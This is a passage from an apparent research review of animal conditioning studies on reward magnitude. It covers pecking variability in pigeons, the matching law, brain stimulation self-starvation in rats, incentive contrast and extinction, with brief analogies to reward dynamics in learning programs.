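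The result for position is more convincing than the result for timing, although only horizontal spread differed reliably. The birds also pecked more slowly for the small, unlikely reward. Across sessions, slower pecking was associated with more irregular timing, but not reliably with a wider spread of positions. Slow pecking may therefore explain the irregular timing, but it explains the spread of positions less easily.

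Stahlman and Blaisdell concluded that variation decreases as rewards get larger. Their data support something narrower. Multiplying each reward's size by its probability gives the average access to grain per trial:

| Access to grain | Probability | Average per trial | Pecking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25.2 s | 12.5% | 3.15 s | less varied |
| 25.2 s | 4.4% | 1.11 s | less varied |
| 2.8 s | 12.5% | 0.35 s | less varied |
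| 2.8 s | 4.4% | 0.12 s | more varied |

Increasing the reward ninefold, from 0.35 to 3.15 seconds, had no detectable effect on the variety of pecking. All of the narrowing occurred below that range. Variation seems to have already reached a floor with a modest reward, although with only six birds, a slight further narrowing could have gone unnoticed.

Rewards in the exceptional condition were also very rare. The birds completed about 50 trials per session, or ten for each colour, so at 4.4 per cent a given colour was rewarded roughly once every two or three sessions. Reward size clearly mattered there, since a ninefold larger reward kept pecking regular even at that rate. But the smaller reward was close to no reward at all, so the comparison is closer to one between a reward and almost none than to one between two good rewards of different sizes.

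### Signs of a floor elsewhere

The earlier experiment by Stahlman and colleagues used a single reward size, about three seconds of grain, and six reward probabilities from 100 down to 0.6 per cent. The horizontal spread of pecks did not change detectably between 100 and 12.5 per cent. It rose sharply as the probability fell from 12.5 to 4.4 per cent, then a little more at lower probabilities. This is evidence about reward probability rather than size, but the curve has the same flat section as the one for size.

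Money has a similar effect on people's eye movements. In *Motivation dynamically increases noise resistance by internal feedback during movement* (2019), the points where people's eyes landed were slightly less scattered when they could earn 10 pence than when they could earn nothing. Raising the sum to 50 pence had no further detectable effect. The scatter may have stopped shrinking because neither people nor animals can move with perfect precision, however large the reward.

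The rule also fails for some features of behaviour. The duration of the pigeons' pecks did not depend on the probability of reward, even though it is the nearest equivalent to how long Gharib's rats held the bar. Contrary to the rule, the vertical spread of pecks was greatest when food was certain. The food cup was below the screen, and Stahlman and colleagues suggest that the birds' pecks drifted down towards it in anticipation.

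In rats, the evidence for the rule is more consistent. Leising, Ruprecht and Stahlman (2014), in *Modulation of Variation by Response-Reward Spatial Proximity*, used one sound to signal certain food and another to signal food on only 25 per cent of trials, or 10 per cent in a second experiment. When food was less likely, the timing of lever presses varied more, as did the duration of every press after the first.

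Leising and colleagues also describe an older experiment in which the reward itself changed. Pecoraro, Timberlake and Tinsley trained rats to find a strong sugar solution in one arm of a maze, then replaced it with a weak one. These rats explored the alternatives more than rats that had received the weak solution all along. Both groups now had the same reward, so its size alone cannot explain the difference, which must have come from what they were used to.

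### Paying animals to vary

In all these experiments, the animals could repeat the same response without losing food. If reward inherently makes behaviour less varied, it should do so even when an animal that repeats itself gets no food.

Barry Schwartz had pigeons peck each of two keys exactly four times, in any order, and found that they settled into fixed sequences even when he required them to vary. In 1985, Suzanne Page and Allen Neuringer showed that the limit of four pecks per key caused much of the birds' poor performance. Without that limit, pigeons could earn food reliably by producing eight-peck sequences that differed from their recent ones. This requirement is called a lag schedule. Under Lag 5, for example, a sequence earns food only if it differs from each of the previous five. As Page and Neuringer raised the lag from 5 to 25, the birds used a larger share of different sequences.

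Neuringer took this to mean that reward can strengthen variety, just as it can strengthen the speed or force of a response. His main evidence was a yoked control, in which animals receive the same pattern of rewards whether or not they vary their responses. These animals repeat themselves much more, so infrequent reward alone cannot explain the variety.

Nergaard and Holth accept that lag schedules produce variety, but argue that they do so by repeatedly withdrawing reward from whatever the animal has just been doing, not by rewarding variety itself. On such a schedule, a sequence that has just earned food earns nothing if the animal repeats it at once. When food stops coming, animals vary what they do, and one of the new sequences then earns food. The yoked control can't rule out this explanation, because a yoked pigeon can go on earning food with one favourite sequence.

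There is evidence on both sides of the debate. Pigeons on Lag 5 have gone through whole sessions in which every sequence earned food, so there was no unrewarded repetition to drive the variety in those sessions. Nergaard and Holth reply that animals can learn to rotate through a few sequences when the requirement is lenient, and that pigeons have done so under Lag 1 and Lag 5. However, the pigeons that learned to rotate were pecking sequences of four, while the sessions in which every sequence earned food involved sequences of eight, for which a fixed rotation would be harder to learn.

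Other findings fit less well with Neuringer's account. A forced pause between pecks usually makes a required response harder to learn, but it makes pigeons better at varying. In one experiment, about 75 per cent of their sequences met the requirement to vary with pauses, compared with fewer than 32 per cent without them. Delaying the food disrupted pigeons that had to repeat a sequence but had little effect on those that had to vary.

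Animals on such schedules tend to repeat themselves more as food gets closer. For example, when only every fourth successful sequence brought food, the first two were more varied than the last two. Nergaard and Holth report that Doughty, Giorno and Miller found in 2013 that this tendency was stronger when the reward was larger. Their pigeons earned food by varying, so repetition made them less likely to get it.

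This makes sense if reward promotes repetition of whatever the animal did just before it, and a larger reward promotes repetition more strongly. It is difficult to explain if variety is an ordinary product of reward, because a larger reward should then have produced more variety. Neuringer himself had found traces of this repetition effect in rats. After a reward, they tended to start the next sequence on the lever they had just pressed, and after a failure they tended to switch.

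Which side is right about the mechanism matters little for the hypothesis about growing rewards, because both agree that animals vary their responses a great deal when they must do so to get food. Rewarding varied responding can therefore counteract the narrowing effect of larger rewards, though apparently not remove it.

### Too eager to wait

Larger rewards can also make animals worse at earning them. Doughty and Richards (2002), in *Effects of Reinforcer Magnitude on Responding Under Differential-Reinforcement-of-Low-Rate Schedules*, gave thirsty rats either 30 or 300 microlitres of water for pressing a lever, but only if they had waited at least 72 seconds since their last press. Pressing too early restarted the wait. With the larger amount, the rats pressed more often and so earned fewer rewards.

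The same happened when the required wait was 18 seconds, and in three pigeons that had to wait 20 seconds for either one or six seconds of grain. The larger reward strengthened the response that produced it, even beyond the point where responding more was useful. A simple exploration argument therefore seems incomplete, because it implies that an animal with more to gain has more reason to stick to what works, which here was waiting.

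The experiment measured how often the animals responded, not how varied their responses were, so it is evidence that a larger reward increases one response, but only indirect evidence of narrowing. The increase does not need a long build-up, since in one phase the rats received the small and large amounts on alternate days and still pressed more on the large-amount days.

None of these experiments raised the reward gradually. Stahlman and Blaisdell kept each colour's reward the same throughout, Doughty and Richards switched between two amounts, and the rats in the maze had their reward reduced suddenly. If variation in the pigeons' pecking really does reach a floor, a slow increase from a tiny, unlikely reward should narrow behaviour early on and then have little further effect. The hypothesis predicts that behaviour keeps narrowing as the reward grows. Testing this would require raising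 the reward in small steps well past the modest level at which pecking has already become regular.

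## How a stronger reward takes time from other activities

The pigeons whose pecking became more regular may not have given up any other activity. To test whether a larger reward takes time from other activities, researchers give an animal at least two things to do and record how it divides its behaviour between them.

### The matching law

In 1961 the psychologist Richard Herrnstein gave three hungry pigeons two keys to peck. Food became available on each key at unpredictable moments, and the next peck on that key delivered it. As Poling, Edwards and colleagues (2011) explain in *The Matching Law*, the birds divided their pecks in the same proportion as their food:

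$$\frac{B_1}{B_1+B_2}=\frac{R_1}{R_1+R_2}$$

Here $B_1$ and $B_2$ are the numbers of pecks on the two keys, and $R_1$ and $R_2$ are the numbers of food deliveries from them. If one key supplies 60 of a bird's 75 deliveries, the bird makes 80 per cent of its pecks on that key.

A pigeon that follows this law never abandons the poorer key, partly because food that becomes available there stays available until the bird returns, which makes an occasional visit worthwhile. When animals choose on separate trials, they typically take the quicker reward every time. How much one reward reduces the time spent on another therefore depends on how the animal earns them, as well as on their size.

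Experiments often depart from strict matching, so researchers use a generalised version, which also has room for reward magnitude $M$:

$$\frac{B_1}{B_2}=c\left(\frac{R_1}{R_2}\right)^{a}\left(\frac{M_1}{M_2}\right)^{m}$$

The factor $c$ represents bias towards one side for reasons other than reward rate or magnitude. The exponents $a$ and $m$ measure the animal's sensitivity to rate and magnitude, respectively. An exponent of 1 means behaviour shifts in proportion to the rewards, and an exponent of 0 means it does not shift. *Within-Session Matching Analyses to Quantify the Effects of Individualized Preferred Interactions* gives a typical value of about 0.8 for $a$ in animals.

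### Size counts for less than rate

Animals usually respond less strongly to the magnitude of a reward than to its rate. Davison and Baum (2003), in *Every Reinforcer Counts*, let six pigeons choose between keys that delivered rewards equally often but in different amounts, with ratios from 1:7 to 7:1. The birds preferred the larger reward, but they were less sensitive to magnitude than to rate. Their sensitivity to magnitude was considerably higher in a second experiment that also varied the rates, so it is not a fixed property of the animal.

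Landon (2003) offers an explanation in *Concurrent schedules*. After each reward, a pigeon temporarily favours the side that produced it, and does so for longer if the reward was large. Both sides trigger these periods of preference equally often when only the reward sizes differ, but when the rates differ, the side that gives rewards more often triggers more of them.

McDowell (2012), in *Selection dynamics in joint matching to rate and magnitude of reinforcement*, simulated animals whose behaviours evolve by selection, recombination and mutation. The ratio of responses to two options varied as a power of the ratio of their rewards, with average exponents of 0.83 for reward rate and 0.68 for reward magnitude, similar to those of live animals. With an exponent of 0.68, if two rewards are equally frequent and one is ten times as large, the larger gets 83 per cent of responses. It would have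 to be about 860 times as large to get 99 per cent.

Real animals may never choose the larger reward exclusively. In *Limits to preference and the sensitivity of choice to rate and amount*, Aparicio, Baum and colleagues (2016) gave rats up to seven food pellets on one side and as few as one on the other, while one side delivered food up to nine times as often. When the larger reward was also the more frequent one, preference levelled off at about eleven to one, or 92 per cent of choices. Amounts above four pellets all had the same effect.

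The equation otherwise fits the data on reward magnitude fairly well. *Testing the linearity and independence assumptions of the generalized matching law* (2011) pooled the few available studies and found one systematic departure. In a single study's most extreme conditions, where one side had a combined advantage of 63 to 1, the animals preferred that side less than the equation predicts, which may also have been a ceiling effect.

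In these experiments the animals chose between two sources of the same reward. For the hypothesis, the more important competitor is everything else an animal might do. Herrnstein proposed a version of the law for this case in 1970:

$$B_1 = k\,\frac{R_1}{R_1+R_0}$$

Here $k$ is the animal's maximum rate of responding and $R_0$ is the reward from all other activities, such as the relief a pigeon gets from grooming an itch. Poling and colleagues report that reviewers have reached opposite conclusions about how well this version fits the data. This version also deals with how often a reward comes, not its size. Costa and colleagues cite research that found no consistent relation between the size of a food reward and how fast pigeons pecked for it when they worked for one source of food at a time. Response rate is a poor measure of dominance, so a better test would record how the animal spends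 its time.

### From stimulation strength to share of time

Peter Shizgal and colleagues developed such a test, in which rats hold down a lever to earn a burst of electrical pulses to the brain. They call the total holding time required the "price". Holding the lever has an opportunity cost, the benefit the rat would have got from resting, grooming or exploring instead. Every second away from the lever delays the next reward, whereas in Herrnstein's set-up a reward stays available until the animal collects it.

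The group's reward-mountain model predicts the rat's share of time at the lever from the strength of the stimulation and how long the rat must work to earn it. A three-dimensional plot of these predictions looks like a mountain, with a high plateau where the stimulation is strong and takes little work to earn.

The calculation begins with the assumption that each pulse makes the stimulated nerve fibres fire once, up to about 340 pulses per second (Breton, Mullett and colleagues, 2013, *Validation and extension of the reward-mountain model*). Above that rate, extra pulses have little effect. The brain appears to add up the firings regardless of which fibres they came from. According to Shizgal's *On the neural computation of utility*, a hundred neurons firing ten times each have the same effect as twenty firing fifty times each.

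The total determines how intense the reward is, along a curve that rises steeply and then levels off:

$$I(F)=I_{\max}\,\frac{F^{g}}{F^{g}+F_{h}^{g}}$$

$F$ is the number of pulses per second, $F_h$ is the number that gives half the maximum intensity, and $g$ is the steepness of the curve. The rat remembers the intensity, and the payoff from the lever, $U_b$, is this remembered intensity divided by the price. The payoff is lower if the reward is uncertain or the lever is hard to hold down.

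Finally, the model compares this payoff with $U_e$, the payoff from everything else the rat could do in the box:

$$\text{share of time}=\frac{U_b^{A}}{U_b^{A}+U_e^{A}}$$

The exponent $A$ measures how sharply the rat responds to a difference between the lever's payoff and $U_e$. Suppose $U_e$ is 1 and $A$ is 3. The rat then spends 50 per cent of its time on the lever when the lever's payoff is 1, 89 per cent when it is 2, and 98 per cent when it is 4.

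This equation has the same form as the best policy under an entropy bonus, with the logarithm of the payoff as the reward and $A$ in place of $1/\beta$. Because of the logarithm, multiplying every payoff by ten leaves the rat's division of time unchanged, whereas scaling the program's rewards by the same factor makes it favor the highest-reward actions more strongly.

### Dominance with the other drives intact

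In the example, $U_e$ stays at 1 throughout, so rest, grooming and exploration are worth as much to the rat as before, even when it spends 98 per cent of its time at the lever. If the experimenter cuts the lever's reward back to 1, the rat again spends half its time on these other activities. A reward can therefore take up nearly all of an agent's time by displacing other activities, without making them less valuable to the agent.

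For the same reason, a large share of time spent on the lever does not show that the other drives are healthy. If the lever's payoff stays at 1 but the other activities lose half their value, the lever's share rises to 89 per cent, just as it does when its own payoff doubles.

Testing a rat at many stimulation strengths and work requirements only partly solves this problem. Breton and colleagues can use this method to tell whether the reward system has become more sensitive, so that weaker stimulation produces the same reward intensity. But a loss of interest in grooming changes their measurements in the same way as a higher maximum reward or a lever that takes less effort.

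### Where stronger stimulation stops helping

Because the reward curve levels off, there is a limit to what stronger stimulation can do. Keep $U_e$ at 1 and $A$ at 3, and suppose that the payoff from the strongest possible stimulation is 4. Suppose also that 100 pulses per second give half the maximum intensity and that $g$ is 4. The table shows the lever's share of time at the original price and at twice that price:

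| Pulses per second | Share at original price | Share at double price |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1% | 0.2% |
| 100 | 89% | 50% |
| 200 | 98% | 87% |
| 300 | 98% | 89% |

Raising the stimulation from 50 to 100 pulses changes the rat's behaviour far more than raising it from 200 to 300, which has almost no effect. When each reward takes twice as much work, the payoff can never exceed 2, so even the strongest stimulation can take up at most 89 per cent of the rat's time. An experimenter who kept raising the strength in small steps would see the stimulation quickly come to dominate the rat's behaviour, then almost no further change. A program's numerical reward levels off only if the developer clips or rescales it.

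Breton and colleagues tested the idea of a fixed maximum in six rats by lengthening each burst of stimulation from a quarter of a second to a full second. The model predicts that a longer burst needs fewer pulses per second to reach a given intensity but does not raise the maximum. The first prediction held in all six rats, but the second held in only three. The other three would work longer for the strongest stimulation when each burst lasted longer.

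The researchers suggest that the electrode reached two reward circuits working in parallel in those three rats. If so, one way of increasing a reward can stop working while another still increases it. However, the longer bursts slightly lowered the maximum share of time the rats spent on the lever, so they did not simply increase its dominance. The researchers noted that the longer bursts also caused more disruptive movements.

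### Brain stimulation against food

In a popular story, rats press a lever for brain stimulation until they starve. Some of the imagery goes back to James Olds, who discovered with Peter Milner in 1953 that rats will work for brain stimulation. Olds (1956), in *Pleasure Centers in the Brain*, introduced the public to rats that could "gratify the drives of hunger, thirst and sex" with electricity. Specialists sometimes omit that the starvation depended on where the electrode was. Shizgal, for example, writes in *Brain Stimulation Reward* only that rats worked for stimulation instead of feeding and so starved themselves.

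In *Effects of the availability of rewarding septal and hypothalamic stimulation*, Routtenberg and Lindy (1965) let hungry rats press for either food or brain stimulation during their only daily opportunity to eat. The electrodes were in either the septal area, towards the front of the brain, or the hypothalamus, which helps to control eating. Rossi and Stutz (1978) note in *The self-deprivation phenomenon* that, in this and later experiments, rats gave up food mainly when the electrode was in the medial forebrain bundle, a tract of nerve fibres that runs through the lateral (outer) hypothalamus. This behaviour is usually called "self-starvation", which means that a hungry rat preferred stimulation to food, not that it died.

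Spies reported a similar result at the same time. Rats with electrodes in the lateral hypothalamus chose stimulation over food even after a long time without eating. Rats with rewarding electrodes elsewhere in the brain did not show this preference.

These results don't show whether the starving rats had stopped feeling hungry. Stimulation might have suppressed their hunger, as Olds's phrase suggests, or the rats might have preferred stimulation even while hungry. Rossi and Stutz distinguished between these explanations. They trained 16 rats to press one lever for stimulation and another, on the opposite wall, for water. For four days, both levers worked during half-hour sessions, which were the rats' only chance to drink. They later repeated the test with food.

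Eight rats almost completely neglected both water and food, and the other eight neglected neither. Once the stimulation lever stopped working, the first eight went back to pressing for water and food. Rossi and Stutz then gave each rat the same stimulation it had earned during the competition, at the same moments in the session, but without requiring it to press the lever. If stimulation removed hunger or thirst, the rats should have eaten and drunk less, but they did not. Those that had neglected food pressed more for it than before the playback, perhaps because they were still making up lost weight.

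Stimulation displaced eating and drinking without weakening hunger or thirst, although it competed with each need for only four days. This is the clearest case of near-total dominance by one reward.

The rats that gave up food and water had pressed faster for stimulation before the competition began, which suggests the stimulation was more rewarding for them. Seven of these eight rats had electrodes in the medial forebrain bundle, and none of the other rats did. Rossi and Stutz acknowledge that they therefore could not separate the effect of reward strength from that of electrode location.

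Other experiments changed the strength of the stimulation without moving the electrode. Shizgal describes one in which he and Kent Conover offered rats a choice between sugar solution and stimulation. The rats preferred sugar to weak stimulation, even at strengths they would work vigorously for when there was no sugar. When the stimulation was strong enough, they chose it over sugar every time. This is direct evidence that a larger reward can stop animals from choosing a competing one, although the experimenters varied the strength from trial to trial rather than raising it over weeks.

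Recent experience also affects the choice. In two further experiments that Shizgal reviews, thirsty rats preferred water to stimulation, but a free burst of stimulation shortly beforehand reversed that preference. A preference that reverses so easily is unlikely to reflect a lasting change in the rats' goals.

### Why stimulation does not satiate

Satiation makes an animal stop eating by reducing the value of food, but it hardly reduces the value of brain stimulation. One of Olds's rats averaged more than 2,000 lever presses an hour for 26 hours.

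Conover and Shizgal looked for the reason by letting sugar solution build up in rats' guts. The sugar then lost much of its value, and some rats came to avoid it, but stimulation lost little or none. In another experiment with a colleague, they depleted rats of sodium, which made salty water far more attractive but had no observable effect on the value of stimulation. Shizgal concludes that the body's signals of need adjust the value of a taste before it enters a common reward signal, and that the electrode acts after this adjustment. Stimulation also leaves nothing in the body that could accumulate and make the rat stop.

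At some electrode sites, hunger makes stimulation more attractive. *Identical "feeding" and "rewarding" systems in the lateral hypothalamus of rats* (1962) reported that every rat that ate when stimulated also pressed for stimulation at a high rate, and that food deprivation often increased the pressing considerably. This may help explain why Spies's rats with electrodes in the lateral hypothalamus did not turn to food as they grew hungrier. It cannot explain every case, because none of Rossi and Stutz's rats ate or drank when stimulated.

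Whether a reward satiates can matter more than its size. In an example with $U_e$ at 1 and $A$ at 3 again, food has a payoff of 4 in the first quarter of the day, and the payoff halves each quarter as the animal fills up. Food takes 98, 89, 50 and 11 per cent of the animal's time in the four quarters, or 62 per cent of the whole day. Stimulation with a constant payoff of 2 starts at half the value of the food but takes 89 per cent of the day. Doubling the food's payoff in every quarter raises its share only to 84 per cent, and larger portions would probably fill the animal sooner.

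A reward that never satiates still has to be large enough to be chosen, since rats preferred sugar to weak stimulation. It also has to remain easy to get. When animals can get food only in the test box and each pellet requires more presses, they press more and largely maintain their intake. When stimulation requires more presses, rats take less of it, although they cannot get it anywhere else. Shizgal suggests that the rat can recognise food as a particular resource that is scarce elsewhere, whereas stimulation carries no such information. So although stimulation can take more of a rat's time than food does when it requires few presses, the rat gives it up more readily when the requirement rises.

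## Gradual and sudden changes in reward, and what remains afterwards

Most of the animals described so far worked for rewards that stayed the same for weeks or changed from one trial to the next. To find out whether it matters how a reward became large, an experimenter has to change the reward and compare the animals with others that received the final reward from the start. Researchers have done this since the 1940s in studies of incentive contrast, an animal's over- or under-reaction to a reward that differs from the one it was used to.

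### Overshoot and undershoot

In *Quantitative Variation of Incentive and Performance in the White Rat* (1942), Leo Crespi let hungry rats run down an alley to food. Some found one small pellet, some found 16 and some found 256. Crespi then gave them all 16. The rats that had been getting one pellet now ran faster than rats used to 16, and those that had been getting 256 ran slower. Crespi called the overshoot "elation" and the undershoot "depression".

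A reliable and lasting overshoot would support the hypothesis, since it would mean that a rat whose reward had increased to 16 pellets works harder for them than a rat that had always received 16. But the psychologist Kenneth Spence doubted that the change in reward caused the overshoot. Wheeler (1974) explains in *Effects of Amount of Postshift Training on Resistance to Extinction* that Crespi's rats had not yet reached their full speed when the reward changed, so some of the later gain may have come from extra practice.

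Results from rats with more practice give Spence some support. Wagner and Thomas (1966), in *Reward magnitude shifts*, gave 20 rats one run a day for a tenth of a gram of food, and after about 60 days raised the reward tenfold. The rats gradually sped up until they ran as fast as another group that received the large reward, but no faster.

Another problem is that rats on a large reward may already be running about as fast as they can, which would hide a real overshoot. Delaying the food slows them down and leaves room for an overshoot, and Mellgren found one this way in 1972. But in *Shifts in Magnitude of Delayed and Immediate Reward* (1975), which used 48 rats, those moved up to a large delayed reward overshot only briefly and not reliably, and a physical limit did not seem to be the reason. Charles Flaherty reviewed the field in *Incentive Contrast* (1982) and concluded that the overshoot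 is real but depends on conditions.

The undershoot is much better established, though it has exceptions too. In *Failure to Obtain Instrumental Successive Negative Contrast*, Sastre, Lin and Reilly reduced the value of a liquid reward in four experiments. The rats then drank less of the poorer liquid than rats already accustomed to it, but they showed no undershoot when pressing a lever, licking an empty spout or running. Wheeler lists other exceptions, such as rats that are not very hungry. The undershoot wears off with further trials, but more slowly if the reduction was large or the earlier training was long.

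According to the hypothesis, behaviour should stay lopsided after the reward returns to its old size. In an undershoot, the opposite happens, and the rat works less for the small reward than it would have if it had never had the large one. An undershoot may not follow a rise and fall either, because Capaldi and Lynch found in 1967 that it does not occur in rats that already know the smaller reward. These rats seem to return to their old level, whereas the program with a collapsed policy keeps taking its usual action because it rarely samples the alternatives.

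### Reducing the reward in small steps

Gonzalez, Gleitman and Bitterman tested gradual change directly in *Some Observations on the Depression Effect* (1962), although they lowered the reward instead of raising it. They reduced rats' reward from large to small in a series of small steps. The rats slowed down gradually and did not undershoot.

The steps apparently have to be small. Shelton reported in 1970 that rats taken from a large reward to a medium one, and later from the medium to a small one, undershot both times, so two steps were too few to prevent the reaction. How small the steps must be probably depends on how well a rat can tell one amount from the next and how long it has to get used to each.

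If the findings on reductions also apply to increases, raising a reward gradually should make the agent overshoot less than raising it suddenly. But increases may not work the same way, since the overshoot is much harder to produce than the corresponding effect of a reduction.

A thesis on reward rate, *The effects of reinforcement rate change in a behavior contrast paradigm*, also set out to compare gradual with sudden reductions. Rats earned food under two light intensities, and the experimenter then stopped the food under one of them, either at once or gradually over one or three sessions. Animals often respond more under the unchanged signal when this happens, but none of these rats did. Further tests showed that they had not learned to tell the lights apart well enough, so the experiment could not show whether the speed of the reduction mattered. In a second attempt with longer sessions,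 nine more rats told the lights apart better but still did not respond more under the unchanged one.

### Raising the reward in small steps

*Effects of Magnitude of Food Reinforcement on Free-Operant Response Rates* (Reed and Wright, 1988) comes closest to the treatment in the hypothesis. Rats pressed a lever for progressively larger food rewards. As the rewards grew, the rats pressed faster once they had started, but they also paused for longer after each reward. The faster pressing looks like growing commitment to the lever, but the longer pauses left time for other activities, so pressing speed alone does not show whether the rats spent more of their time on the lever.

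How a rat earns its food affects whether larger rewards make it press faster. The Behaviorist Book Club, a website that summarises research on behaviour, describes a later experiment by Reed (1991) with one to four pellets per reward. When food came after an unpredictable number of presses, larger rewards made the rats press faster. When it came for the first press after an unpredictable interval, larger rewards made them press more slowly. Pressing faster earns a rat more food under the first schedule but hardly any more under the second. When Reed offered both schedules together, however, the rats pressed more on the side with the larger reward.

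Neither experiment can isolate the effect of a gradual increase, because neither had a second group whose reward jumped to the same final size. No published experiment appears to have made this comparison while matching the animals' total training. Conditioning research therefore neither directly supports nor directly refutes the claim that a gradual increase is especially powerful.

### Why the size of a step might matter

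The oldest explanation of contrast is emotional. Wheeler describes the version that Spence and Abram Amsel developed, in which a rat that has often found a large reward comes to expect it, and this expectation motivates it to run. Finding a small reward frustrates the rat. It soon begins to anticipate the frustration as it runs, and this anticipation provokes behaviour that competes with running. Over more trials, the rat comes to expect the small reward, its frustration fades and its running recovers. If the reward shrinks in a series of small steps, the expectation can adjust along the way, so the rat is never very frustrated. Crespi's elation would be the corresponding emotion when rewards increase.

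E. J. Capaldi's sequential theory treats the memory of the last reward as a cue and does not involve emotion. A rat used to large rewards has learned to run when it remembers a large one. After a reduction, it remembers a small one, which is a less familiar cue for running. Small reductions change the cue only slightly. Any sudden change, including an increase, makes the cue less familiar, so the theory explains the undershoot but not an overshoot.

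In a third account, the animal judges each reward against a comparison level that shifts with its recent rewards. There is evidence that such comparisons affect learning as well as effort. In *Reward Adaptation and the Mechanisms of Learning*, rats drank the same sweet reward with each of two flavours. Contrast made the reward seem better in the setting with one flavour and worse in the setting with the other, and this difference in perceived value drove what the rats learned about the flavours.

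The comparison level $c$ can follow the same rule as the value estimates of a learning program, with $r$ as the latest reward and $k$ as the speed of adjustment:

$$c \leftarrow c + k\,(r-c)$$

Suppose $k$ is 0.1 and an animal is used to a reward of 1. If the reward jumps to 10, it is 9 points above the comparison level on the first trial, and the gap falls below 1 point after 21 trials. If the reward instead rises by 0.1 per trial for 90 trials, the gap grows to about 1 point and stays there until the rise ends. If the same rise is spread over 900 trials, the gap never exceeds 0.1.

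The gaps add up to 90 points in all three cases, because the comparison level has to rise 9 points and each trial moves it by a tenth of the gap. If the animal's extra effort is proportional to the gap, the total extra effort is also the same. A slow rise spreads this effort over so many trials that an experimenter might never notice it. In every case the gap closes once the reward stops rising, and the overshoot disappears.

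In *Adaptive Coding of Reward Value by Dopamine Neurons* (2005), Tobler, Fiorillo and Schultz recorded dopamine neurons in monkeys that saw cues announcing one of two possible amounts of liquid. The neurons responded to prediction errors, but they also adjusted their sensitivity to match the spread of the possible amounts, so they distinguished the larger from the smaller about equally well whether the two were close together or far apart. In 2016, Diederen and colleagues used brain scans to find similar scaling in people. Responses rose more steeply with prediction error when rewards varied little, and in the midbrain this adjustment developed over several trials.

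This range adaptation resembles the normalisation that removes the effect of reward size from much of language-model training. It could favour either a sudden or a gradual increase. A sudden jump arrives while the system is still tuned to small differences and should produce an unusually strong signal, whereas a slow rise gives the system time to adjust.

But a slow rise also keeps the range of recent rewards narrow, which makes small differences count for more. In the example, spreading the rise over 90 trials makes each new reward 1 point higher than the comparison level. The standard deviation of recent rewards, weighted in the same way, is 0.95, so the gap is about 1.05 standard deviations. Over 900 trials, the gap and the standard deviation are both a tenth as large, so the gap is still about 1.05 standard deviations. A system that rescaled completely would respond as strongly to each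 step of the slower rise as to each step of the faster one, and the slower rise has ten times as many steps.

This is the best theoretical case for a special effect of gradualness, but it is fragile. If the rewards also varied at random with a standard deviation of 1 point, the gap would be 0.73 standard deviations during the faster rise and 0.10 during the slower one. Real rewards and neurons are noisy, and an animal may not detect very small steps. Both experiments used amounts that varied around a fixed average, so nobody knows how the dopamine signal behaves during a long, steady rise.

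### When the reward stops

Experimenters most often test persistence by extinction, in which the reward stops altogether. In runway experiments, animals trained with larger rewards usually give up sooner, which is not what we would expect if larger rewards simply strengthened a habit. Wheeler cites three studies from 1968 to 1970 in which rats that had most recently received larger rewards stopped running sooner. The theories of contrast can explain this, because losing a large reward is more frustrating and easier to notice.

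Practice may remove the effect of reward size. In *Reward magnitude and instrumental responses* (1970), some rats received 500 milligrams of food and others 45. After extended training, the amount had little or no effect on performance, and among rats rewarded on only some trials, the difference in extinction also disappeared. If a large reward gradually built up a dominant habit, more training should have increased the difference between the two groups.

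Other experiments contradict the runway result. Davenport and Flaherty, in *Extinction of differential reward magnitude discrimination in a discrete bar-pressing situation*, had each rat press for five pellets on some trials and one pellet on others, and the rats did not give up sooner on the five-pellet trials. In *Extinction of Consummatory Behavior in Rats*, rats drank either a weak or a strong sugar solution in twenty short sessions and then found the spout empty. The rats used to the weak solution stopped staying near the spout sooner. However, approach to a drinking spout may follow different rules from running or pressing for food.

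Shelton's experiment with medium rewards also included extinction, after all the rats had spent 40 trials on the small reward:

| Reward in the three phases | Persistence in extinction |
|---|---|
| small, small, small | longer |
| large, medium, small | longer |
| large, large, small | shorter |
| medium, medium, small | shorter |

Rats whose reward was reduced in two steps persisted as long as rats that had only ever had the small reward. Shelton suggested that the two groups that gave up sooner had not fully adjusted to the small reward, so losing it frustrated them more. However, one of those groups had the same final reduction, from medium to small, as the two-step rats. The earlier reduction must have helped the two-step rats, perhaps by making the second one easier to get used to.

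Wheeler tried to test Shelton's explanation by giving half the rats 80 trials on the small reward instead of 40. The 64 rats received 11, 8 or 4 pellets. Those given the larger rewards unexpectedly ran more slowly even before any reduction, which made the extinction results impossible to interpret.

The order of rewards also matters. E. D. Capaldi reported in 1970 that a rat's earlier reward affected its persistence only if the reward had gone up. In experiments inspired by the sequential theory, animals that received a less preferred reward followed by a more preferred one generally persisted longer in extinction than animals that received the two in reverse order. This held for the size, delay and quality of the reward. According to the theory, the rat learns that a poor outcome comes before a good one, so it keeps running after a poor outcome.

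This is the strongest evidence in runway research that a rising reward leaves some persistence behind. But the sequences were often only a few trials long and repeated daily, rather than forming one slow increase. They were also compared with a falling reward, whereas testing the hypothesis requires a comparison with a reward that was large throughout. And a rat that keeps running to an empty food cup hasn't necessarily lost interest in anything else.

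### A hidden trace of the larger reward

An animal can also remember a large reward while behaving as though it has forgotten it. For the first 43 days, Wagner and Thomas gave one group of rats a tenth of a gram of food per run and a second group of 20 rats a full gram. Both groups then received the small reward for 16 days. The rats used to the large reward slowed down, and after four runs the two groups were equally fast.

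When both groups then got the full gram, the difference returned. The rats that had received it before reached their final speed within four runs, while the others took longer. Wagner and Thomas call this faster relearning a savings effect.

The rats did not set off any faster, and the difference between the groups was greatest close to the food. They had apparently kept some expectation of what the food cup might hold, since a general increase in eagerness to run would have made them faster from the start of the run.

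Running speed alone would not have revealed the trace during the 16 days. The trace did not keep the rats running fast for a small reward, so it was not dominance by any of the four measures. It is closer to a readiness to resume the earlier behavior, which may also play a part in relapse to drugs. Because the rats received the large reward on their first day, the experiment does not show whether a gradual increase would have left a stronger trace.

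### Behavioural momentum

The psychologist John Nevin proposed that persistence and speed of responding are separate properties. In *Behavioral momentum and the Law of Effect*, Nevin and Grace (2000) compare behaviour to a moving body, with response rate as its velocity and resistance to change as its mass. A history of rich reward in a situation adds mass, so behaviour there should be harder to disrupt. They also treat preference as a second measure of this mass, which predicts that the reward an animal prefers is also the one whose pursuit is hardest to disrupt.

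To test this, an experimenter usually trains an animal under two signals, one for richer rewards and one for poorer ones, then disrupts responding under both, for instance by feeding the animal beforehand, and compares each response rate with its level before the disruption. The Behaviorist Book Club summarises two results that fit the theory for reward magnitude. In a memory task, pigeons' pecking and memory held up better with larger rewards, both after feeding and in extinction. Rats' responding resisted extinction more when they had been trained with four pellets at a time than with one.

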